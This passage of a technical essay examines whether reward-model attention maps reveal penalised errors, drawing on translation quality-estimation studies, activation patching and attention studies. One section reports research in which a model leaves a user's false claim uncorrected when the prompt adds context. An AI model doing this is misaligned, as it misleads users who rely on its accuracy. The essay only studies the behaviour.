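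*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes the faithfulness of attention weights as still debated. It avoids the question by replacing attention heads with short programs and measuring what the model then does. The equivalent for a reward model is to change something and measure the score.

### A test for reward models

The experiment proposed earlier, which compares attention on an error with attention on its correction, becomes a test of faithfulness if one also records the penalty. The procedure has four steps:

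1. Write pairs of responses to the same prompt that are identical except for one inserted error, across several kinds of error.
2. For both versions, record the last token's attention to the span in the last layer, averaged over heads, as a share of the attention on the whole response.
3. Calculate the penalty for each pair.
4. Check whether the pairs with the largest rise in attention also have the largest penalties.

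As before, the error and its correction should have the same number of tokens. Different pairs are hard to compare if their errors are at different positions. In Dangal and Shakya's measurements on three small decoders, the average weight on a token 80 positions back was 82 to 92 per cent lower than on a token 5 positions back. Errors near the end of a response could therefore show larger rises in attention than errors near the beginning simply because later tokens already receive more attention. Inserting the same error early in some responses and late in others would show whether this happens.

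Rare words are harder to control for, because a wrong word is often also an unexpected one. One solution is to test each word in one answer where it is wrong and another where it is right. For example, 1968 is the wrong year for the Apollo 11 landing but the right year for Apollo 8's orbit of the Moon, and the reverse is true of 1969. If attention rises on "1968" in both answers, the rise is due to the word rather than the mistake.

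The test also needs baselines. The uniform baseline is the share of attention the span would receive if every token in the response got equal attention. A random-token baseline uses other spans of the same length from the same response to show how often a span gets a high share by chance. Replacing some correct words with equally correct ones shows how much attention and scores vary when no error is involved.

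### Four invented pairs

Suppose a reward model scores four pairs of responses. Each response has 100 tokens and each error is two tokens long, so the uniform baseline is 0.02. Suppose also that only 5 per cent of random two-token spans receive more than 0.045 of the attention.

| Error and correction | Attention after repair | Attention with error | Rise | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = 112, not 102 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
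| Moon landing in 1968, not 1969 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Capital of Australia is Sydney, not Canberra | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Water boils at 90 °C at sea level, not 100 °C | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.3 |

Attention appears to overlap very well with the errors. Each of the four errors receives more attention than its correction and than 95 per cent of random spans. This attention is between 2.5 and 6 times the uniform baseline.

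The model penalises the arithmetic mistake heavily and the wrong year hardly at all. The wrong capital doesn't change the score, and the wrong boiling point raises it. Attention rises most for an error with no penalty and least for the arithmetic mistake, which has the largest penalty. The rank correlation between the rise in attention and the penalty is −0.4.

Attention has no sign, so arguably it should predict only the size of a change in score. But counting −0.3 as 0.3 makes the two rankings exact opposites, and the correlation falls to −1. With only four pairs, this would happen by chance one time in 24, so a real study would need hundreds of pairs.

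Nearly all of the average penalty of 0.45 comes from the arithmetic mistake, so it would also be misleading to take the average as evidence that the model is moderately sensitive to errors. If replacing correct words with equally correct ones typically moves the score by 0.3 in either direction, the arithmetic mistake is the only one of the four errors that the model clearly penalises.

### What would count in favour of attention

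If attention weights show which errors a reward model penalises, then over many pairs attention should rise clearly on errors that lower the score, while on errors that do not lower it, attention should stay close to its level on harmless edits. The rise should also predict the penalties in new pairs better than simple features of the error, such as its position, its length and the rarity of its words. It should predict them about as well as a signed gradient does, or there would be little reason to use attention.

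A stronger test would be to train a copy of the reward model on pairs whose labels don't depend on whether dates are correct, until correcting a date no longer affects the score. If attention shows which errors the model penalises, the extra attention on wrong dates should disappear in the copy, but the extra attention on arithmetic mistakes should remain.

Attention weights and the penalty could be strongly correlated because both result from something that earlier layers had already detected, so a correlation would not show that the penalty passes through those weights. To check this, one could run the model on the response with the error but use the last-layer attention weights from the repaired version. If this removed much of the penalty, the weights would be part of the cause. If the score hardly changed, they would be at best correlated with the penalty, though still useful if they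 predicted it reliably.

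## Evidence from translation scorers with marked errors

Machine translation offers the comparison with marked errors that is missing for reward models. Neural models have scored whole translations for years, and annotators have marked the wrong words in many of those translations. Most of these models perform quality estimation, which means they read a source sentence and its machine translation and output a single number, without seeing a correct translation. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021) reasoned in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* that a good scorer probably relies on errors, as people do. If so, the words that best explain a low score should be the wrong ones.

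### How to compare a heat map with marked words

*The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) reports on a competition in which several teams worked on the same data. In one example, a Romanian sentence about Serbian troops pursuing the retreating Austrians was translated as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". Three annotators rated the translation and marked the words that explained their rating. At least two of them marked "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal".

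Suppose a heat map ranks "withdrawal" first, "Austria" second, the correct word "pursuing" third and "in" fourth, with the other six words below. Recall at top K takes the K highest-ranked words, where K is the number of errors, and gives the share of them that are wrong. Here two of the top three are wrong, so it is 0.67. AUC (area under the curve) is the share of pairs of one wrong and one correct word in which the wrong word ranks higher. There are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the map gets only "in" and "pursuing" the wrong way round, so AUC is 20/21, or 0.95. Average precision goes down the ranking, notes at each error what share of the words so far are wrong, and averages the results:

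(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92

A random ranking has an average AUC of 0.5, whatever the number of errors. Its average recall would be 0.3 here, because three of the ten words are wrong, and higher in a translation with a larger share of wrong words.

All three measures need at least one error, so researchers leave out flawless translations. A good result therefore means that a map can be used to find the error in a sentence that contains one. A map of a flawless translation also has a darkest word, but these measures don't count that as a false alarm.

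### Which layers match the errors

Fomicheva and colleagues trained scorers on human ratings from 0 to 100, starting from XLM-R-base, a 12-layer multilingual model in which every token can attend to every other. They compared attention, averaged over heads, with three other methods: integrated gradients, LIME and the information bottleneck. The information bottleneck adds as much noise as it can to the vector at each position while preserving the prediction, and treats positions that tolerate little noise as important. A word counted as an error if a professional translator had changed it when correcting the translation.

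The table gives results for translations into English with at least one error. "Top word" is the percentage of sentences in which the highest-ranked word was wrong.

| Method | Romanian AUC | Estonian AUC | Nepali AUC | Romanian top word | Estonian top word | Nepali top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 67 | 45 | 87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 72 | 61 | 90 |
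| Information bottleneck | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 50 | 42 | 78 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 29 | 54 | 72 |
| Translation system's word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 55 | 59 | 77 |
| Model trained on word labels | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 76 | 79 | 96 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 27 | 34 | 63 |

Attention clearly did better than chance, and about as well as integrated gradients on AUC. The single word with the most attention was a less reliable guide. In Estonian, that word was a translation error in 45 per cent of sentences, compared with 34 per cent for a randomly chosen word.

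For every method except LIME, the researchers used labelled errors to choose the layer. Layers 9 to 11 worked best for all three languages. This fits earlier findings that models of this type mix in context in their middle layers and partly recover each word's own identity in the last ones. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect sentences with randomly inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped words. It was almost perfectly accurate, and the corrupted words stood out in its later layers too.

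They argue that attribution to the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, can hardly succeed. "Austria" is an English word and is wrong only because of the Romanian sentence, but its embedding contains no information about that sentence. LIME, which works on the input words, was close to chance in Romanian. But the argument isn't conclusive, because deleting an input word changes every later layer, and a gradient taken at the input also passes through all of them. LIME may have failed because deleting "Austria" leaves "pursuing" without an object, which may make the translation worse. Or the score may not depend much on the marked words, in which case LIME would be right and the other maps misleading.

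The row for word probabilities ranks words by how unlikely they were under the translation system. This ranking doesn't use the scorer, yet it matched the errors about as well as the scorer's attention did, which is a reason for caution about attention. Rare words may partly explain this. When the scorer predicted low quality, the words with the highest attribution tended to be rare in the translation system's training data. Translation systems probably make more mistakes on rare words, so a map that only highlighted rare words would seem to detect errors fairly well.

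### The 2021 shared task

The organisers of the Eval4NLP competition collected between 1,000 and 1,410 translations in each of four language pairs and asked annotators to mark the words that explained their ratings. This gave cleaner labels than deriving them automatically from corrected translations. In the Romanian set, annotators marked 13 per cent of the translated words, while labels from corrections covered 22 per cent. In one sentence about Serbian troops, the correction changed the word order, so the automatic method labelled every word as wrong. The annotators still disagreed a good deal. Their agreement on individual words, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0.45 in Estonian to 0.67 in Romanian.

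The table gives the AUC of selected entries on the translated words.

| Entry | Method | Romanian–English | Estonian–English | Russian–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto | Attention trained on artificial error labels | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| IST-Unbabel | Selected attention heads, weighted by vector length | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gringham | Similarity between words | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
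| HeyTUDa | Several gradient methods combined | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Baseline | SHAP | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Baseline | LIME | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Baseline | Random | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

On the fourth pair, German–Chinese, NICT-Kyoto reached 0.85 and no other entry got above 0.71.

The two best-known attention entries did very well, but the winner, NICT-Kyoto, provides little evidence about ordinary attention because its model was trained to mark errors. The team created artificial error labels by comparing machine translations with human ones, then trained the model to predict these labels as well as the score.

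Gringham's entry calculates the score from how well the words of the translation match those of the source, so a badly matched word lowers the score. The explanation is therefore faithful to at least this last step of the calculation. The trade-off was a less accurate score, whose correlation with human ratings in Romanian was 0.78, compared with 0.90 for IST-Unbabel's.

HeyTUDa took its gradients with respect to the input embeddings, and the organisers think this is why it did poorly.

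### Choosing among 384 heads

IST-Unbabel's entry is the closest to reading attention from a reward model, because the team trained its scorers only on whole-sentence ratings. *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task* (Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team got a good map from the model's attention. Their main model has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23, with 16 heads each, which gives 384 maps. For each map, they averaged the attention each word received from all positions and compared the result with marked errors in Romanian–English translations.

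| Map | AUC |
|---|---|
| Last layer, averaged over heads | 0.52 |
| Layer 18, averaged over heads | 0.74 |
| Layer 18, head 3 | 0.79 |
| The same head, weighted by the length of the value vectors | 0.81 |
| Combined with another head and a map from a second model | 0.84 |

The usual heat map, in the first row, is barely better than chance. The averages for the three layers below it were between 0.55 and 0.58, and even the best single head in the last layer reached only 0.60. Choosing the right layer produced 0.22 of the total gain of 0.32, or about two-thirds. Choosing the best head added 0.05, the weighting that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed added 0.02, and combining maps added 0.03.

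The rules of their track barred the team from training on word labels, but the team used such labels to see which heads worked and to make these choices. The figures in the table are somewhat inflated because they come from the same data. The choice still held up on new sentences, where the combined map scored 0.88.

The best layer was different in another model. Treviso's team also trained a scorer from a copy of the same network that had already been trained on another collection of translation ratings. Its best head for Romanian was in layer 23, the last layer, where the first scorer's heads had been close to useless. The two networks had the same size and design and were trained for the same task, but their most informative heads were five layers apart, so nobody could have known which layer to plot without labelled errors.

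A year later, a largely overlapping team won most of the language pairs in a similar competition. In *CometKiwi*, Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) multiplied each attention weight by the length of a gradient instead of the length of a value vector, and averaged the five heads that best matched labelled errors. Using gradients helped less than picking and combining heads did. On errors marked by experts, the average of AUC, average precision and recall at top K was 0.510 with value vectors, 0.524 with gradients and 0.563 with several heads combined. On labels from corrections, the figures were 0.562, 0.563 and 0.588.

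The same team tried to find good heads without error labels by letting the scorer learn from the ratings alone how much each head should contribute to the score. With the same model, this raised the result on correction labels by 0.003 to 0.006 and lowered it slightly on expert labels. For translations into Yoruba, which had no development data, they reused the heads they had picked most often for other languages.

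### COMET, UniTE and critical errors

Some scorers also read a human translation, called the reference. *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) studied two of them, COMET and UniTE. COMET processes the source, the translation and the reference separately, then combines the results. UniTE reads them together, so attention can link a word in the translation to its counterpart in the reference. The researchers compared several explanation methods with error spans that experts had marked in news and TED talks, again using the five best heads for the attention methods. The table shows the average AUC over three language pairs.

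| Method | UniTE, source only | UniTE, source and reference | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.620 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Attention × gradient length | 0.660 | 0.693 | 0.669 |
| Gradient length | 0.576 | 0.606 | 0.582 |
| Similarity between word vectors | 0.604 | 0.646 | 0.679 |

These figures are lower than those from the competition, although the researchers again chose the attention heads. Recall at top K never averaged more than about 0.35, so at best roughly a third of the top-ranked words were errors.

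Word similarity, which compares each word's vector with the closest one in another text, did best for COMET. The figure for COMET uses only the reference. Rei and colleagues conclude that the best explanation depends on a model's architecture, since COMET cannot compare the texts through attention.

They also ran the similarity method on XLM-R, the network COMET's developers started from, before any training on translation ratings. Its AUC was 0.664, slightly below COMET's 0.679, so more than nine-tenths of COMET's improvement over chance was present before the model learned to score. A map can therefore match marked errors well while containing almost no information about what training taught the scorer to penalise.

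To test more serious mistakes, the researchers used a program to insert about 2,600 errors into correct Chinese–English translations by reversing meanings, swapping names, changing numbers or adding invented content. The explanations found these errors more easily than the mostly minor ones in the expert data, and invented content was the easiest to find for both scorers. This may be partly because the invented passages are long, with one taking up most of a clause. Recall at top K rises with the share of wrong words, even for a random map.

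COMET's explanations often missed wrong numbers, wrong names and reversed meanings. The researchers take this as a sign that COMET doesn't penalise such errors severely enough, as earlier tests of the metric had also suggested. But the explanations alone can't show this. The similarity method flags words with no close match, and two different numbers may have similar vectors, so it could miss a wrong number that COMET does penalise. Since the researchers had each translation with and without the error, the difference between the two scores would have been more direct evidence than the explanations.

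In one example from Rei and colleagues, a German translation about a couple having a bite to eat at a dog park, experts marked a single major error, the verb "griffen". COMET gave the translation a low score of 0.68, and its map highlighted words that weren't wrong. Rei and colleagues call the score faithful to the explanation, even though COMET's assessment disagrees with the experts'. If they are right, this map explains COMET better than one highlighting "griffen" would have, but it would count as a failure in every table above.

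### What has replaced these systems

Developers increasingly train models to list translation errors directly. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two Google systems based on Gemma 3, an open language model. One gives a score, and the other lists error spans with their severity and type. The 2026 edition of WMT, the main annual machine translation conference, lists error detection as the first task in its evaluation competition. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that systems still have difficulty detecting errors accurately and balancing missed errors against false alarms. A separate error detector can be very useful to translators, but it does not explain why another model gave a low score.

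Other evaluators write out their reasons. *Remedy-R* (2025) tests whether such explanations are "faithful", here meaning that the source or the translation supports each claim, as judged by another language model. An explanation that described a real error would pass even if the error had no effect on the score.

Research on attention has largely moved to the models that produce the translations. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model spreads its attention differently when it writes a wrong word. On texts that six professional translators had each corrected, using attention spread to find the errors gave an average precision of 0.18, against 0.17 for chance. A measure based on the model's word probabilities reached 0.26, and the best model trained on labelled errors reached 0.33. When the researchers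 used one translator's changes to predict another's, the score averaged only 0.28. Because translators disagree about the errors, no attention map could match all of their corrections, and a study of reward models would also need several annotators unless the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) are more positive about attention. They fed attribution maps from one translation model into a smaller one, and attention maps improved its translations more than most gradient maps did. This tests whether the maps are useful in training, as dividing a reward among tokens does. Another network of the same type also found attention maps the easiest to reproduce, so these maps may have helped because their form suits such networks.

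### How far this carries over to reward models

Translation is in one respect a favourable case for attention. The annotators' ratings largely reflect errors, and in the shared task the same people gave the rating and marked the words behind it. The scorer can also check each word against the source sentence. Training does less to make a reward model track errors, because the model learns from choices between whole responses, which may depend on tone or length, and often has to detect false statements using only what it learned in training.

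The competition's translations are also much shorter, averaging between 18 and 24 words and punctuation marks. An AUC of 0.88 means that an average error ranks below 12 per cent of the correct words. If two words are wrong, that is about two correct words in a 20-word sentence but about 36 in a 300-word response, where a reader would have to look through dozens of dark words to find the mistake.

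The near-chance result for the last layer is not direct evidence about reward models. The scorer that produced it combines the vectors from all its layers and averages them over all the words, so its last layer has no special role, whereas a reward head uses only the last token's vector from the last layer. In these scorers, a wrong word's vector can also include information from the whole sentence, including later words. In a decoder, a word's vector can include information only from that word and earlier ones, so if a later sentence shows that a date is wrong, the attention map might highlight that sentence instead of the date.

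The difference between plausible and faithful explanations does carry over to reward models. Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* that the shared tasks test only plausibility. In the translation studies, methods that delete words and measure the change in the score generally matched the marked errors worse than attention did. On Treviso and colleagues' Romanian data, deleting one word at a time gave an AUC of 0.59, against 0.79 for the best attention head. Deletion is a crude test, but its results should agree better with the attention maps if those maps showed what lowers the score.

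An auditor could copy the method that worked for translation by inserting known errors into some responses, finding the heads that attend to them, and using those heads on new responses. This might produce a useful error detector, but not the plain heat map that people usually read. It would also select heads for attending to errors, and a head can attend to every wrong date without affecting the score.

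## What interventions inside the models show

Researchers can test whether a score depends on a particular part of the network by changing that part while the model runs and checking whether the score changes. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf did this with two reward models and got very different results from those of a quicker method that reads the network without changing it. No published study appears to have run such an experiment on pairs of responses that differ by a single error. However, several groups have intervened in models that generate text, and some of them studied attention to false statements.

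### Dividing the score among components

The quicker method is component attribution, which breaks down the score over all the layers and not only the last. In a model with 32 layers, the last token's final vector is the sum of its starting vector and 64 additions, one from the attention and one from the MLP in each layer. Taking the dot product of each with w divides the score into parts:

r = w·(starting vector) + sum over layers of [w·(attention output) + w·(MLP output)] + b

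To explain a preference, one subtracts each component's contribution to the worse response's score from its contribution to the better one's. If the MLP in layer 20 adds 2.0 to the better response's score and 0.5 to the worse one's, it accounts for 1.5 of the gap. In the last layer, the attention contribution is the sum of the token contributions c_i. Nadaf leaves the final normalisation out of these products, so the contributions add up to the score only approximately.

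The pairs came from RewardBench, a benchmark that gives a better and a worse response to each prompt. Nadaf used about 695 pairs for each model: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. ArmoRM has no single weight vector w, because it combines 19 scores in proportions that depend on the prompt. Nadaf used the average of its 19 weight vectors, so the ArmoRM results are more approximate.

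Adding up the parts from the bottom layer up shows how the gap between two responses develops. The table gives the depth at which the gap first reached half its final size, where 0 is the bottom of the network and 1 is the top. Figures after ± are standard deviations across pairs.

| Kind of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
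| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

Half of Skywork's gap appears only near the top, but the model may detect a bad answer earlier. Earlier layers may hold the information in a direction perpendicular to w, where it adds nothing to the sum until a later layer converts it.

Nadaf then ranked the components by the size of their contributions. For helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last MLP was in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in both models. In Skywork, the three components that most often made the top ten were always MLPs from the last four layers. In ArmoRM, the second-to-last layer's attention was the third most frequent for safety and correctness, but made the top ten for only about half the pairs. The last layer's attention was not among the three most frequent components for any of these kinds of pair in either model.

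It is also hard to tell from the leading components what was wrong with a response. In Skywork, any two of the four kinds of pair shared at least nine of their ten leading components, so a list of these components would hardly distinguish a factual mistake from a wordy answer. In ArmoRM, any two kinds shared between six and eight.

### Swapping activations between two responses

Activation patching changes the network and measures the effect. For a single error, it takes three runs:

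1. Run the model on the repaired response and store the output of one component.
2. Run the model on the response with the error and record the score.
3. Run the model on the response with the error again, replace that component's output with the stored one, and record the new score.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives a standard formula for the result. Applied to reward scores, it becomes

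share restored = (patched score − score with the error) / (score after repair − score with the error)

The share of the penalty that a patch restores is the resulting rise in score divided by the penalty. If the Apollo answer scores 3.1 with the wrong year, 3.9 with the right one and 3.7 after the patch, the patch restores 0.6 of the 0.8-point penalty, or 75 per cent. If the penalty is zero, the share is undefined, so patching can explain only errors that affect the score. The choice of responses to compare also matters, because the experiment tests every difference between them at once. To isolate the effect of the year, the two responses must differ only in the year.

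Attribution and patching can disagree even when both are accurate. Suppose attention in layer 12 writes a signal to the last token that the year does not match the event. The signal's direction is orthogonal to w, and the last MLP lowers the score by 0.8 only when it receives the signal. Attribution assigns 0 to the attention and −0.8 to the MLP, but patching either one changes the score by the full 0.8. If two heads carry the same signal and either is enough to trigger the MLP, patching one head alone changes nothing, while patching both removes the penalty.

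Interactions between neighbouring layers are another reason for disagreement. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, layers tend to undo part of what the layer below added. The additions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, whereas random vectors have a cosine near zero. When the researchers changed the size of one layer's addition, the next layer's correction changed with it.

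Suppose one layer adds 3.0 to the score and the next subtracts 2.0. Attribution lists both numbers, but removing the first layer's addition might lower the score by only 1.0, because the correction would disappear too. Patrawala and colleagues found this effect mainly in the lower two-thirds of the layers. It developed during pretraining, so reward models with a Llama 3 base probably have it too.

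### Attribution against patching in two reward models

Nadaf patched in the opposite direction, putting outputs from the worse response into a run on the better one and measuring how much the score changed. Testing all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with ten seconds for attribution. He tested only three pairs in each model, each of a different kind. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of a component's attribution and the size of its patching effect.

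| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Three of these six figures are statistically significant, and all three are negative. If attribution predicted which components the score depends on, all six would be strongly positive.

In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the MLPs in layers 31, 30 and 29 had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but the late MLPs had almost no patching effect. The largest patching effects came from the MLPs in layers 0 and 1 (30.31 and 11.53) and the attention in layer 0 (6.09). In the correctness pair, the attention in layers 11, 9 and 14 had the largest patching effects, between 13 and 16.

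Nadaf explains the disagreement by saying that other paths through the network can make up for a missing late MLP, but nothing can replace the early layers. In the library's documentation, Nadaf advises using attribution to explore and patching to check important claims.

But redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP. Only the final normalisation and the reward head come after it, so no later component can compensate. If the 5.60 is the difference between the two responses, as seems likely, replacing this MLP's output at the last token with its output for the other response should change the score by roughly that much.

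The way the patch handles length may explain this result. The patch copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. When the worse response is shorter, the last token of the better one keeps its own activation, so patching the last MLP cannot change the score. When the worse response is longer, the last token of the better one receives an activation from partway through the worse one. In both cases, the patch doesn't test what the last layer adds at the last token.

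The largest effects are also hard to interpret. Replacing the entire better response with the worse one would change the score by the gap between their scores, which averaged 6.4 for helpfulness pairs in Skywork, but a single patch changed it by 30.31. Unless this pair had an unusually wide gap, the patch must have put the network into a state that neither response would produce.

Patching the MLP in layer 0 is close to swapping the words of the text, because positions have exchanged very little information by then. But the swap is incomplete, since each position keeps the embedding of its original word. A large effect from this patch may show only that the score depends on the words, or that combining the original embeddings with the patched output disrupted the network.

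The results also depend heavily on individual components. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation was +0.42 and the rank correlation was +0.125. Nadaf says single extreme values cause such differences. One pair of each kind is too few to tell how often attribution and patching disagree.

### Consequences for the last layer's attention

Nadaf's patching experiment replaced the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so it did not test attention weights and cannot show which tokens mattered. It still gives a reason to be cautious about attention weights. A component's attribution failed to predict the effect of a patch, even though it includes the value vectors, the direction of w and the sign of the contribution, all of which an attention weight leaves out.

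The attribution results are more directly relevant to the usual heat map, which shows the last layer's attention. In Skywork, that attention was not among the leading direct contributors to the score, so the map covers a part of the network that seems to add less than the MLPs around it. However, some of the last MLP's contribution may depend on information brought in by the attention just below it, and attribution can't separate the MLP's own effect from the attention's.

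In the correctness pair, patching attention had the largest effects at layers less than halfway up the network, well below those people usually plot. But this is a single pair, and the effects were about three times the average gap for correctness pairs, so the patches may have disrupted the network here too.

Pairs that have the same number of tokens and differ only in one error would avoid most of these problems. Every position would line up with its counterpart, and the patch would introduce only the effects of the error. Researchers could also patch the attention weights and the value vectors separately.

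In the earlier invented example, correcting the date raised the total from −0.30 to +0.50 without changing the weights. Patching the weights would therefore restore none of the penalty, while patching the value vectors would restore all of it. The heat map would not explain the penalty, even though the penalty passed through the last layer's attention.

### Consistency heads in models that generate text

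Researchers have patched attention weights directly in models that generate text. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters detect arithmetic errors. Each prompt contained a simple problem, a solution such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and a statement about the solution that the model completed with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". They put a wrong number in either the sum or the final answer, then used a fast gradient-based approximation of patching to find the connections that affected the verdict. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the connections were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour.

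Most of these connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer rather than the last token. They included what the researchers call consistency heads, which compare numbers. These heads were in layers 12 and 13 of 28 in the general-purpose Qwen model and in layers 4 to 10 in the Llama model. In a consistency head, attention between the final answer and the sum is high when their digits match and low when they do not, so an error shows up as low attention. Other heads attend strongly to numbers that do not match. Averaging over heads mixes the two kinds, so the error might not stand out.

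Heads that only compare numbers should miss an error that appears in both the calculation and the stated answer, so Bertolazzi and colleagues tested solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". The general-purpose Qwen model was right about both the flawed solution and its correct version in only 12 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent when the error appeared once. Across the four models, the figure for repeated errors ranged from 3 to 41 per cent.

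All four models completed the sums correctly every time. But in most of them, the correct result could be read from the internal vectors only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads had compared the numbers. When the researchers copied a vector from layer 22 of the Qwen model back into layer 1, accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

To test whether attention controls the verdict, researchers took the attention weights of six consistency heads from prompts with an error only in the sum and substituted them when the model processed prompts with a repeated error. Accuracy rose significantly, and after comparing this with the effect of six randomly chosen heads, they concluded that the consistency heads govern error detection. However, they also multiplied the substituted weights by 3.1, so the weights summed to 3.1 instead of the usual 1. The result shows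 that the heads can change the verdict when amplified, but is weaker evidence of how much they matter at normal strength.

A reward model trained from one of these networks could inherit such heads. It might then penalise a final answer that contradicts the working, but not a mistake that the response repeats consistently. This is only a prediction, since reward models are trained to predict preferences, not to judge whether arithmetic is correct. The usual heat map would not show these heads, because it shows what the last token attends to near the top layers, while these heads link one number to another in the middle layers.

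### Attention to false claims

Two studies already mentioned report that models attend more to a false claim when they answer badly, but the studies define a bad answer in nearly opposite ways.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* counts a response as a failure when the model goes along with a false claim in the request. The attention analysis uses 134 such requests, all from tests of one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model corrected the false claim when it saw the request alone, but did not correct it when the prompt added details such as the user's background, a required format and an instruction not to comment further.

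Attention to the request at least doubled in the later layers when the model did not penalise the falsehood, but this compares long prompts with short ones. To adjust for length, the researchers divided the attention per token by what each token would get if attention were spread evenly. This adjustment can itself create a difference. Suppose the request has 20 tokens and receives 30 per cent of the attention in both a 30-token prompt and an 80-token prompt. Each request token gets 0.45 times the even share in the shorter prompt and 1.2 times in the longer one. The adjusted figure is 2.7 times as high in the longer prompt, although the request receives the same proportion of the attention.

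Longer prompts push the adjusted figure up, so they may explain part of the increase in the later layers, but they can't explain the decrease to about 0.6 times in the early layers.

The researchers could locate the false request by measuring how much attention to it rose between the early and late layers. In Qwen, the located text overlapped with the request by an average of 82 per cent. But the target was the whole request, such as one to describe the features of the Tesla Model S "when it first launched in 2008", not just the wrong year. Without the same test on true requests, we can't tell whether the rise in attention is related to falsehood. The same applies to the near-identical internal vectors and uncertainty levels, which the researchers take as evidence that the model registers the error in both conditions. These similarities show that the added context hardly changed how the model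 processed the request, but they don't show that it recognised the mistake.

An intervention gives better evidence about when the model settles on a response. The researchers calculated the average difference between the last token's vectors in the two conditions and added it while the model was writing. In a test on 20 prompts, adding it at layer 11 produced a correction in 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a random direction. Adding it at layer 31 produced a correction in only 5 per cent. This suggests that the model has largely settled on its response before the later layers. However, the added vector had the same length at every layer, and because internal vectors usually grow longer in later layers, it may have been too small to have much effect at layer 31.

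*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* tested ten models on whether a speaker believes a claim. The right answer is yes even if the claim is false, but the models often checked the claim instead, so their wrong answers often came from reacting to a falsehood they should have ignored. On false claims, they were right 25 per cent of the time when their written reasoning checked the facts and 76 per cent of the time when it did not. High attention to the claim therefore tended to accompany acting on its falsehood, whereas in *Knowing but Not Correcting* it accompanied leaving the falsehood uncorrected.

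The regression that controls for claim length has this form:

attention share = a + d × (1 if the answer is wrong, otherwise 0) + e × (tokens in the claim)

The coefficient d is the difference in attention between wrong and right answers for claims of equal length. It stayed positive in all ten models and was significant in the same nine. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.0059, almost the same as the unadjusted difference, so length explains very little of the effect there. The regression does not account for how obviously false a claim is. A more obvious error could both draw more attention and make the model more likely to check the claim.

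The researchers then tested whether attention to the claim caused the wrong answers. While the model wrote its answer, they lowered this attention by subtracting a constant from the attention scores before the softmax. They chose the constant for each model using a small, separate set of questions. The table gives results for five of the ten models, with attention shares for false claims and accuracies averaged over true and false claims.

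| Model | Attention share, right answers | Attention share, wrong answers | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 0.038 | 0.071 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.011 | 0.016 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.022 | 73.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.054 | 0.071 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.015 | 0.015 | 40.1 | 37.7 |

Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly improved. Its accuracy on false claims rose from 59 to 71 per cent, while its accuracy on a control task that asked whether the same claims were true fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. Reducing the attention did not help Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which had the largest relative difference in attention. The intervention blocked only the direct route from the claim to the answer, so information about the claim could still reach the answer through other positions in the prompt.

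### Why attention to an error may not change the output

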